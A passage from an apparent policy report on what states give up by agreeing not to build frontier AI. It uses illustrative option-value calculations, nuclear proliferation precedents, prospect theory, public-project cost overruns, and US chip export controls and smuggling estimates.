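|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's dilemma, ignoring the small benefits he grants | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
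| Fears a cut-off and distrusts Chinese models | 0.2 | 550 | 50 | 150 |
| Fears a cut-off but would use Chinese models | 0.2 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Distrusts Chinese models but has a reliable promise of access | 0.05 | 550 | 50 | 75 |

These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. A state willing to run Kimi K3 in an emergency already has most of a reserve, because nobody can withdraw weights it has downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this kind of hedge, along with running models on domestic machines and negotiating guaranteed access. Training a separate model is worth the cost mainly to a state that cannot trust the available weights or expects foreign developers to stop publishing them. Brookings sees the strongest case for domestic AI systems in hospitals, power grids and railways, where regulators may refuse a Chinese system regardless of price.

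A reserve can benefit a state that never uses it. In a common economic model of bargaining, each party gets the value of its alternative to a deal plus half of what the deal adds beyond both parties' alternatives. Improving a state's alternative by 10 units therefore raises what it gets from the deal by 5. This applies only where a government negotiates with a supplier. Most customers pay a published price, which one country's model would hardly affect.

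The essay's main precedent is POSCO, a South Korean steel company. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, and in 1981 it called POSCO the world's most efficient producer. But a steel mill works for decades, while a reserve model starts to go out of date as soon as it is released, so the state has to keep paying for new ones. It also needs chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, according to Brookings. If Washington stopped chip exports, the state could still run its reserve model on the chips it had installed, but it would find it harder to train successors.

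### Where the agreement draws the line

An agreement can bar only frontier systems, or it can bar near-frontier ones as well. Suppose a state could run a smaller programme that aims only for a near-frontier system, costs 50 units and succeeds half the time. With *N* − *A* at 150, the programme is worth

0.5 × 150 − 50 = 25.

If the agreement bans only frontier systems, the state loses what a frontier attempt would have gained beyond those 25 units. If it also bans systems just behind the frontier, the state loses the value of whichever attempt is worth more.

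| Success chance *p* | Gain from a frontier attempt | Loss if only frontier systems are barred | Loss if near-frontier systems are barred too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 160 | 135 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.01 | −20 | 0 | 25 |

The lower line adds less than a fifth to the price of restraint for the state with the best odds, but it accounts for the whole price for a state with a 2 per cent chance of success. A state loses nothing under a frontier-only agreement unless its chance exceeds 3.25 per cent, because only then is the frontier attempt worth more to it than the smaller programme. If 50 states each had a 2 per cent chance and could afford the smaller programme, they would together lose 1,250 units under the lower line and nothing under a frontier-only agreement.

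The price under the lower line is very sensitive to *N* − *A*. When *N* − *A* is 60, as it is for a state that would use Chinese models, the smaller programme loses money and the state gives up nothing under either line. When it is 300, the programme is worth 100 units, which the state loses if the programme is barred.

Existing proposals differ in which models they would let a state train. Forethought's ban on frontier training would let a state keep a national model that trails the frontier. The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Scher and colleagues propose is much stricter. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The Apertus team used about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, six times the limit. The 8-billion version took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, just under the limit.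 Switzerland could therefore still have trained the 8-billion version, which translates for Ticino, but not the larger one.

A fixed limit on compute also becomes less restrictive over time. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as Scher and colleagues' limit allows. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a state could train an equally good model within the limit after about nine months. If it falls threefold a year, that would take about 15 months. Part of the state's loss is therefore a delay, unless the agreement also restricts research into more efficient training.

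Much of the 25 units is the price of insurance against a cut-off, so a reliable promise of access could replace that part of the payment. In the example, the smaller programme would no longer be worth building if the state put the chance of a cut-off at 10 per cent or less, instead of 20. A supplier could make its promise more believable by placing a copy of a strong model on computers inside the state, so that a dispute would stop updates but not the service. The supplier would then have to trust the state to guard the weights.

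## Who gains at home from a national AI programme?

Taxpayers bear most of the cost of an attempt to reach the frontier, while researchers, suppliers, host regions and ministers gain from the spending itself, whether or not the model comes close. The option formula omits this split because it treats the state as a single owner who collects every gain and pays every cost.

In the running example, a state with a 0.01 chance of success pays 100 units for an attempt that brings in 80 on average, 20 from the frontier prize and 60 from near misses. It loses 20 units on average by trying, so its option to try is worth nothing. If laboratories and contractors still come out 5 units ahead after their own costs and taxes, everyone else loses 25 units. Each taxpayer loses so little, though, that few will follow the AI budget closely. The laboratories and contractors' gain doesn't depend on the odds,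 so if the chance of success fell to 0.001, they would still gain 5 units while the country's expected loss grew to 38.

### Three explanations from nuclear politics

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) sets out a "domestic politics model" alongside most writers' assumption that states seek the bomb because of a military threat. In this model, the push for a programme comes from officials and scientists in the state's nuclear establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose party or voters favour the bomb. Scientists often start because the work is exciting and brings their laboratories money and prestige. They find sponsors in the military, and together they shape what the government believes about threats and costs.

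If the model is right, a programme can begin before the threat that later justifies it, and can end because power changes hands at home. South Africa fits both predictions. It began research on nuclear explosives in 1971, on the authority of the minister of mines, and its scientists tested a scale model in May 1974. The scientists said the nuclear and mining industries wanted the explosives for mining and scientific standing. Officials did not consult the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. President de Klerk said in 1993 that South Africa had built its bombs because of Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola from 1975. He had asked for a report on dismantling them as soon as he became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. Sagan thinks he feared leaving them to a government led by the African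 National Congress.

Lavoy, in *Nuclear Proliferation over the Next Decade*, focuses on "nuclear mythmakers", the people who persuade a country's leaders to pursue the bomb. They stress that the country is insecure or lacks standing, present the bomb as the best remedy, and argue that it is technically, economically and politically feasible. They then tie these beliefs to the country's culture and priorities. In this report's terms, their argument about feasibility is a claim about *p* and *C*.

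Lavoy's best example is Homi Bhabha, who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission. Two weeks before China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Bhabha repeated that India could explode a device within 18 months of a decision. A week after the test, he said a 10-kiloton bomb would cost only $368,000, about a tenth of what other Indian officials and American experts calculated. Sagan adds that Bhabha put the cost of 50 bombs at under $21 million, which left out the reactors, the plutonium separation plants and the other work the scientists would have to drop. Prime Minister Shastri opposed an arsenal partly because of a cost estimate of $42–84 million, and he rebuked legislators for quoting Bhabha's numbers. He still gave way in part and approved a secret project that would let India set off a "peaceful" explosion within six months of a final decision.

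Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed the project and stopped it. After Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who approved the nuclear test of May 1974. The defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the test, and nobody asked the armed forces how nuclear weapons would affect their plans. Gandhi's support rose by a third from a record low in the month after the test, although her crackdown on a rail strike at the same time probably helped.

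Lavoy thinks persuasion is not enough without a real threat, and he also gives a case where it failed. Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez promoted the idea of nuclear weapons, but his political, economic and military advisers doubted that the country could build them or would benefit from them.

Etel Solingen, another political scientist, criticises earlier work on domestic politics for mostly listing the groups involved, and looks instead at how a government's supporters make their living. Banks, exporters and monetary authorities need foreign markets and loans, which a weapons programme puts at risk, so governments that rely on them tend to give such programmes up. Sagan uses her work to explain why new civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil, backed by banks and exporters, abandoned nuclear programmes that had served the armed forces and the atomic bureaucracy. A purely military explanation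 would predict that Argentina would keep its programme, because it had lost the Falklands War to a nuclear power in 1982.

Other scholars think these accounts go too far. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries and concludes that domestic politics cannot replace security as the main explanation, because threats from abroad shape politics at home. The historian George Perkovich disagrees about India. According to South Asian Voices' *Quote of the Week*, his book argues that domestic factors there, including individual personalities, mattered at least as much as outside threats. Sagan admits that nobody has a developed theory of when such coalitions form and win. The cases are good evidence that a programme's backers can change its timing, its design and the cost estimates that leaders hear, but weaker evidence that they can create a programme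 where no threat exists.

### Where the money for sovereign AI goes

The clearest winner is Nvidia. Its "sovereign AI" revenue more than tripled to over $30 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, with customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, according to New Kerala's *NVIDIA CEO*. That is about 14 per cent of the $215.9 billion in total revenue reported in NVIDIA (2026). In the next quarter, sovereign revenue was more than 80 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the transcript in Moomoo's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027 Earnings Conference Call*.

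Nvidia also promotes the idea behind these sales. It told investors that "every country will build and operate some parts of its AI infrastructure", as they do with electricity and the internet. This resembles the method Lavoy describes, since the seller presents both the need and the remedy. But Nvidia gains less from sovereign customers than $30 billion suggests, because chips are scarce and other buyers would probably take most of what governments did not. Sovereign customers do give Nvidia a wider customer base. The largest cloud companies bought about half of its data-centre products in that quarter, and its latest forecast assumes no data-centre chip sales in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

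Cloud companies earn money from running the sites, and the US government is now helping American suppliers win more of this business. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes a Commerce Department programme, open for applications since April 2026, in which companies form consortia and compete for federal support to sell bundles of chips, cloud services and models abroad. So part of the pressure on governments to buy AI infrastructure comes from outside the country. Builders and power companies at home also get work, since four-fifths of the newest projects are infrastructure, but most of the money for chips goes abroad.

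Universities and national companies gain mainly from building models. The university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 built the Emirates' K2-Think. Of the 50 language-model projects that *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts, 43 publish their weights in some form or have announced that they will. Anyone can then run the model, so its developer earns little by selling it. Developers instead gain grants, salaries, reputation and experience, mostly before anyone can tell how good the model is. Particular industries also benefit. South Korea has a project to build a model for shipbuilding, and Taiwan has one for finance.

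Regional governments have quickly started AI projects of their own. CNAS counts six new sub-national projects in the first half of 2026, in Bavaria, Tamil Nadu, Odisha, Sarawak and Ulsan, as many as in the previous three years combined. Earlier projects included a language model in Catalonia and a supercomputer in the German state of Hesse. A region that hosts a data centre gets construction work and perhaps tax revenue, and if the national government helps fund it, taxpayers elsewhere share the cost.

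Ministers gain something to announce. An announcement brings attention at once, as Indira Gandhi's nuclear test did, while a verdict on the programme may take years. India added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, after an international AI summit in Delhi that showcased two models from national projects.

### Profit, persuasion and price

It takes different evidence to show that these groups profit, that they make the government more optimistic about its chances of reaching frontier AI, and that they lead it to demand more in return for restraint.

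There is good evidence that Nvidia profits from national AI programmes, because it publishes its revenue. The evidence is incomplete for others, such as universities and regions. Project lists and budgets show who receives money, but a university may do no better from an AI grant than from any other, and a region may spend more on attracting a data centre than the centre brings in.

Bhabha shows that an expert with an interest in a programme can mislead a government about what it would take. There is much less evidence of this in AI. CNAS finds that most countries recognise that building a competitive model from scratch is unrealistic, so the backers have not convinced them that *p* is high. Nvidia urges countries to build infrastructure, which they can do without trying to reach the frontier. A ministry's internal forecasts from before and after it dealt with a supplier, compared with an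 independent estimate, would be stronger evidence.

Backers could also understate the cost of the attempt without changing *p*. Suppose the success chance is 0.02. The frontier prize is then worth 40 units on average and the near miss 60, which together just cover the true cost of 100. If advisers understate the cost as badly as Bhabha did, the government expects to pay 10 units for benefits worth 100, a net gain of 90. At the true cost, raising its estimate of *p* from 0.02 to 0.065 would have the same effect, because each extra 0.01 adds 20 units. Cost may be easier to get wrong, since a government that knows it is unlikely to lead the world may still believe a low quotation for chips and buildings.

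There is no direct evidence that backers raise the price of restraint, because no state has yet negotiated a payment for giving up frontier AI. But they could raise it by persuading the government to overvalue an attempt, which would lead it to ask for more. If they fail to persuade the government but can block the deal, it may have to ask for enough to buy them off. In that second case, the state with a 0.01 chance would ask for 5 units to give up an option that is worth nothing to the country as a whole.

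### Who pushes back

Finance ministries are the most likely opponents, since they see the full cost. Shastri objected to the cost of an Indian nuclear arsenal, and Leicht doubts that any treasury today would happily pay its share of his $500 billion plan.

Voters near new data centres may object to higher electricity bills or to the sites themselves. Leicht budgets $80 billion for political support, about a sixth of his total. This is a rough guess at what it costs to keep voters' support.

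Companies that already use foreign models have little reason to pay for a domestic one, and some earn money by helping foreign suppliers. In Honduras, the state telecoms company, Hondutel, is the local partner for a platform built by the Californian firm MeetKai. Solingen's theory suggests that such firms, along with exporters that need the American market, would favour restraint if a frontier programme put their access at risk. The division is less clear for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because a national model could improve an exporter's products. A Korean exporter might therefore want both open markets and a national model.

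An international agreement can strengthen these opponents. Sagan argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave some officials in foreign and defence ministries a career interest in keeping it, and gave domestic critics of nuclear weapons a stronger case. A finance minister who wants to refuse a popular but hopeless AI programme could likewise point to a treaty commitment. In the example, an agreement that stopped the attempt would leave the country 20 units better off even without any payment.

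### Whom to compensate

Most proposals would pay states, which in practice means their treasuries, and this may do little for the people who would block a deal. If the backers in the example receive 1 per cent of the payment, through lower taxes or better services, it would have to be 500 units for them to recover their 5. That is more than three times what the state with a 0.10 chance gives up. A benefit that went directly to the backers could cost 5 units.

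A sensible government would pass on part of the money to its laboratories. But laboratories know that it could easily break a promise of research funding once the treaty is signed and the next budget is tight. A benefit that the donors deliver directly, for as long as the state complies, is more credible.

Sagan recommends that outsiders offer nuclear scientists other work and other sources of prestige, as the United States did by funding joint civilian research with Russian weapons laboratories. CNAS argues that a government is more likely to welcome an exported American AI system if the country's own industry has a part in it. This argument is based on a few deals, and nobody has tested it on an agreement about restraint.

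| Group | What a national programme offers | What an agreement could offer instead | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Grants, chips, publications | Remote computing time, posts in joint research | Skills and compute can raise *p* |
| National developer | Contracts, subsidised chips | Orders for models in health, industry or the national language | Keeps together a team that could later aim higher |
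| Host region | Building work, tax revenue | A data centre that runs approved models | The chips may also be able to train models |
| Ministers | A visible national project | A new institute, a seat on the governing body | Loses its appeal when the government changes |

Chips or training that improve a state's odds of reaching frontier AI also raise the price of its restraint, so the drawbacks can outweigh the savings. Remote computing time is safer, because the supplier can see roughly how much a project uses and can cut off access. Paying those who could block a deal also rewards the threat to block it, which would give researchers in other countries a reason to start a frontier project of their own.

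The number of backers an agreement has to win over depends on what it bans. Few of the groups above would lose anything under a ban on frontier training alone, but the stricter limit that Scher and colleagues propose would also rule out national models as large as the bigger Apertus model.

Donors could also give a country's finance ministry a reason to oppose a suspect programme. Sagan suggests deducting the programme's estimated cost from the country's international loans. Solingen has since edited a book on sanctions and rewards, and said in an interview in POSSE's *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* that she particularly wanted to learn who gains and loses from them inside the target country. The book draws mainly on Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea, so its lessons may not apply to Canada or South Korea.

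Benefits for laboratories and regions will not persuade a truly frightened government to hold back. Lavoy reports that Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani officer, believes American military aid and sanctions could never have stopped Pakistan from building the bomb, because its leaders believed after their defeat by India in 1971 that the country's survival depended on it. A government that fears losing access to foreign AI in a crisis would likewise need a guarantee of access that it trusted, and research posts would be no substitute.

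## Do governments overrate long odds, or have they other reasons to try?

A government may give a small chance of reaching frontier AI more weight than it deserves, even if no laboratory or supplier has lobbied it. Psychologists have measured this tendency in individuals. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure sums of money. The typical student valued a 1 per cent chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff, and a 1 per cent chance of $400 at $12, three times its average payoff.

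Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to the answers. It gives the weight *w* that people put on a chance *p* when they choose:

*w*(*p*) = *p<sup>g</sup>* / (*p<sup>g</sup>* + (1 − *p*)<sup>*g*</sup>)<sup>1/*g*</sup>.

If *g* were 1, the weight would equal the chance. For gains, the median student had a *g* of 0.61, which makes a 1 per cent chance count as about 5.5 per cent. The table applies the curve to the running example, where the frontier prize is worth 2,000 units, near misses add 60 and the attempt costs 100.

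| True chance *p* | Weight *w* | Prize at true odds | Prize as weighted | Gain from trying, true odds | Gain from trying, as weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 2 | 29 | −38 | −11 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 20 | 111 | −20 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 0.081 | 40 | 162 | 0 | 122 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 100 | 263 | 60 | 223 |

A state with a 1 per cent chance would lose 20 units on average by trying, but it now expects to gain 71. The chance at which an attempt seems to break even falls from 2 per cent to under 0.2 per cent.

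But this calculation uses only part of the theory. Tversky and Kahneman also found that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that each further unit won or lost matters slightly less than the one before. If a government counts success as a gain of 1,900 units, a near miss as a gain of 50 and failure as a loss of 100, the full theory predicts that it will not make the attempt at a 1 per cent chance of success. The break-even chance is about 1.7 per cent, close to the true figure of 2 per cent. Overweighting small chances therefore matters most for a government that does not feel the cost as a loss, perhaps because the cost is spread thinly across taxpayers.

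The curve is also least reliable at the low chances that matter here. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for chances between 5 and 95 per cent. They warn that people may greatly overweight a smaller chance or ignore it altogether. A government that ignored its 1 per cent chance of reaching frontier AI would ask for nothing in return for restraint.

### From students to cabinets

Politicians seem to share the habit in a milder form. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) tested members of the Dutch parliament. The members departed from strict calculation in the directions the theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. They judged gains and losses more by votes than by policy, so a costly AI programme that loses few votes may not feel like a loss to them. *How politicians make decisions under risk* likewise reports that politicians broke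 the rules of rational choice but followed them better than students did.

Cabinets may be as prone to bias as individuals, even though they decide as a group. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that push foreign policy towards confrontation, such as a readiness to gamble when facing a loss. Carly Wayne, one of the team, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be as prone to these biases as individuals. The team does not list the weighting of small chances among them, so this is indirect evidence about how a cabinet would treat a 1 per cent chance of a very large gain.

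People who learn odds from experience make the opposite mistake and choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, review experiments in which people draw repeatedly from a computerised gamble instead of reading its odds. When an outcome had a chance of 5 per cent or less, choices that treated it as less likely than it was were on average 13.3 percentage points more common among these people than among those who had read the odds.

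Governments outside the United States and China have never made a serious frontier attempt, so they know the odds only from reports and other countries' stories. That makes them more like the students who overweighted rare outcomes. Hertwig and Wulff also describe findings that people grow more confident in a claim when they hear it repeatedly, whether or not it is true. A national strategy that restates its ambition every year could have this effect on the ministers who read it. But a finance ministry that has paid for several failed industrial projects has some experience, and may underrate the next project's chances. According to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, most research has treated rare outcomes and extreme ones separately, while the frontier prize is both rare and extreme.

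### Public projects and their forecasts

The evidence on costs is stronger because it comes from real government decisions. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public projects and found cost overruns and benefit shortfalls that chance could not explain. Dams cost nearly twice their estimates on average (an overrun of 85 per cent in the paper's text, 96 in its table). Benefits made up for the overrun in only about one project in five.

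Suppose a frontier programme overruns its budget as dams do. A government that will end up paying 100 units expects to pay between 51 and 54. The attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and brings in 80 units on average, so the government expects to gain 26 to 29 units when it should expect to lose 20.

Dams are an imperfect guide to data centres. The data are also biased, because governments tend to build the projects whose estimates look best, and these often have the largest errors. Forecasts may be less wrong for unapproved programmes, which are the ones an agreement would usually stop.

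*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) separates honest optimism from deliberate misstatement. Either can lead to a project like the Channel Tunnel, which a later analysis found had cost the British economy $17.8 billion more than it brought in. The remedy for optimism is "reference class forecasting", in which the forecaster adjusts a new estimate based on how the outcomes of similar past projects were spread around their estimates. Deliberate misstatement calls for penalties as well, because a promoter who wants a low estimate will choose flattering comparisons.

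For frontier AI, the method could correct estimates of the cost, *C*, much better than estimates of the chance of success, *p*. Large data centres and supercomputers provide a record of costs, but past bomb and airliner projects leave *p* very uncertain.

### Reasons that do not depend on winning

A programme with poor odds of reaching the frontier can still be worth funding. Chatham House reviewed national strategies and found five common motives for domestic AI: security, growth, better public services, geopolitical leverage and national values. It also found that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. If that is right, most national programmes don't show that governments overrate *p*, because most governments have other aims.

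One such aim is to develop skilled people. Those who have trained a model themselves can better judge what foreign models do and what risks they bring, which helps a government buy and regulate them. Some of the benefit goes abroad, however. British research produced DeepMind, but Google bought the company in 2014 for around $500 million, and Chatham House links the sale to a steady flow of AI specialists to the United States.

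Insurance has become a more pressing reason to try since the loss of access in June 2026. Even before that, Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argued that many countries were hedging in case Washington changed the rules, restricted access or used their dependence as leverage. Governments also have a legal worry, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. A government can avoid that with a domestic system of modest quality.

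Status and influence are harder to value. Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in AI research and applications by 2030, a target it could reach without coming near the frontier. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that some countries pursue sovereign AI to gain influence over how the world governs the technology, and warns that the money may go to duplicated or unused facilities. Its publisher, Brookings, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell the kind of service a domestic programme would replace. Brookings says the donations did not influence the findings.

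Still, in *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that some middle powers understand how important AI is but do not see that their own frontier projects will almost certainly fail. He says such a project "fails extraordinarily slowly", because a government that has put a few hundred million into it is always tempted to wait another year before admitting the waste. This is his judgement, without data behind it, and he has co-written a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies. But it does describe how a programme could continue when neither the odds nor the side benefits justify it.

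### What India's budget can and cannot show

We can check this against India's programme, because Chatham House gives both its budget and its aims. The strategy is worth $1.25 billion, a hundredth of the $125 billion that Leicht's proposed coalition would spend in one year. The government wants public–private partnerships, Indian-made models and wider access outside the big cities, with uses in health care, farming and the country's many languages. A model a year or two behind the frontier could serve all these aims if it handled Indian languages well and was cheap to run.

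The size of India's budget does little to show whether the government overrates its odds or has other reasons to spend. If India spent the whole budget in one year, the contest formula with *r* at 2 would give it a 0.0025 per cent chance of success. With a prize of 2,000 units, that chance is worth 0.05 units and costs 1. A government that cared only about the frontier would have to overrate its odds twentyfold to justify the spending. But Tversky and Kahneman's curve, extended far below the range it fits, turns 0.0025 per cent into 0.16 per cent, which is about sixty times higher. Since the curve could explain almost any small budget, India's aims are better evidence, and they suggest that it is not trying to reach the frontier.

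South Korea's motives are harder to judge. In June 2025 it announced $75 billion for sovereign AI, sixty times India's figure, and its lead strategist wants control of the whole system, so that no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. A country could have that independence with a weaker model, but it could also spend this much because it hopes to catch up.

### If the odds were zero

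One question separates the two explanations better than budgets do: would the government still fund the programme if it knew that *p* was zero? Let *B* be the value of everything the attempt brings apart from the model itself, such as skills, status and influence. (Insurance against lost access is already part of *N* − *A*.) The gain from trying is then

*p*(*F* − *A*) + *q*(*N* − *A*) + *B* − *C*.

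| Other benefits *B* | Gain at *p* = 0.01 | Gain at *p* = 0 | What a well-informed government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −40 | Never tries |
| 30 | 10 | −10 | Tries, but would stop if *p* were zero |
| 150 | 130 | 110 | Tries in either case |

If the government with no other benefits makes the attempt anyway, it has probably overrated its odds or underrated its costs. The government with 30 units of other benefits has misjudged nothing, yet it would stop if its odds were zero, so being unwilling to continue at zero odds does not prove a mistake. It is more informative to learn that a government would continue at zero odds, because its spending is then weak evidence of what it believes about *p*.

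A "yes" also suggests that the government could agree to restraint without giving up much. Suppose the government with 150 units of other benefits signs a ban on frontier systems that lets it run the same programme short of the frontier. It loses at most 20 units, whereas it would lose 130 if the agreement closed the programme. Its belief about *p* still affects what it asks for. If it treats its 1 per cent chance as 5.5 per cent, it will think that it loses 111 units even under the narrow ban.

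Nobody can run this test directly, so negotiators would have to look for signs. The first is what the government funds. A single very large cluster and a team hired from a leading laboratory mainly serve a frontier attempt, while language data and computing time for universities are useful even if the state never reaches the frontier. Chatham House notes that British plans count on computing power from foreign partners as well as domestic sites, which would be odd if Britain meant to beat those partners. The second is how the government responds to bad news. If the leaders double their budgets, a government that wants the frontier should match them or give up, while one that wants skills can carry on. This sign is less clear in the slow failures Leicht describes, because a government may also carry on to avoid embarrassment. Its statements from before anyone offered to pay for its restraint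 are more reliable than those it makes during the talks.

### Paying for a belief or correcting it

A government that acts as if its 1 per cent chance were 5.5 per cent will want about 71 units to give up an option that is worth nothing. Those offering inducements can pay that price or try to persuade it that the option is worthless.

Persuasion can correct only a false belief, and people can overweight long odds without holding one. Tversky and Kahneman told their students the exact odds, and the students still overweighted them, so a government could accept the 1 per cent figure and still ask for 71. Where the belief is wrong, attempts to correct it have had mixed results. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes an experiment in which negotiators who had been warned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better. In another, an attempt to make people aware of a different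 bias strengthened it. Kertzer and colleagues also discuss "reactive devaluation", the tendency to discount an idea because the other side proposed it. A low forecast is easily discounted in this way if it comes from the people who would save money by it, so it would be better for an outside body to make the forecast, and to start with costs, where there are past projects to compare.

Paying the price a government asks secures its restraint sooner, but it rewards overconfidence, whether real or feigned. A conditional payment avoids part of this problem. Suppose donors promise 1,300 units only if a developer outside the United States and China reaches the frontier by an agreed date. A government that puts the chance at 5.5 per cent values the promise at about 71 units, while donors who put it at 1 per cent expect to pay 13. A government that was only pretending to be confident would turn the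 offer down, because it would know how little the promise was worth. The scheme's weakness is that another country's success is only a rough proxy for the signatory's own. If every capable state signed, nobody would make the attempt that could trigger the payment.

The forecasters may be wrong instead. Experts greatly overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread, but the World Bank was too pessimistic about South Korean steel. Outsiders also cannot see how committed a government is, which partly determines *p*. A donor who thinks the forecasters' 1 per cent and the government's 5.5 per cent are equally likely to be correct should use the average, 3.25 per cent. The option is then worth 25 units, about a third of what the government asks for.

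## Do export controls make restraint cheaper to buy?

Donors may be able to lower a government's odds of reaching frontier AI instead of disputing those odds or paying compensation that reflects them. The United States can do this because the leading AI chips are American designs, and it has restricted who may buy them since 2022. A state with fewer chips is less likely to succeed, so it gives up less by agreeing to abstain and should need less compensation.

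In the running example, a state with a 0.10 chance of reaching frontier AI gives up an option worth 160 units. If chip controls halve that chance, the option is worth 60. Controls that instead doubled the cost of the attempt, from 100 units to 200, would have the same effect. Either way, the donors save 100 units.

### The controls since 2022

The first controls came in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. BIS, the department's export-control office, said the controls were meant to limit both what China could buy and what it could manufacture. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, that round aimed to delay China's development of advanced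 AI and impair its chip industry.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies kept preferential access, countries under an American arms embargo faced a near-total ban, and every other country got a cap on its chip imports. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Allies in the middle tier protested. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so nobody can measure what the caps would have done.

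US policy towards China then went back and forth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It relented in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for China, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. By May 2026 it had approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for clearance from the Chinese government, according to Forkast.

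The rules in force at the end of 2026 date from 19 November and include the licence requirement for overseas data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions how far BIS's legal authority extends. The new rules also formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

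Buyers in about 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips will end up in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that buyers with American headquarters are exempt in the first five countries. An American company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. The number of chips in the country may hardly change, but the compute available to domestic developers may fall, and that matters most for the country's odds of reaching frontier AI.

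### What the controls did to China

China is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent across Epoch's range of estimates.

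The controls explain much of that gap. Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Memory is an even tighter limit in 2026. Huawei still depends partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and if it used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, but expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

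Export controls raise the cost of computing power, as shown by Huawei's flagship data centre at Horinger, which has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. That is roughly twice what Leicht budgets for his coalition's chips and data centres, and the site uses about three times as much electricity for the same computing power.

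Smuggling has undone part of the export controls' effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of all China's compute, with a range from roughly a fifth to more than half. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales, and gives about 700,000. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

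If a third of a developer's compute is smuggled, the developer has 1.5 times as much as it would have without smuggling. In the contest formula with *r* at 2, that more than doubles a small contender's chance. But smuggling is expensive, because the chips can resell for well above the manufacturer's price.

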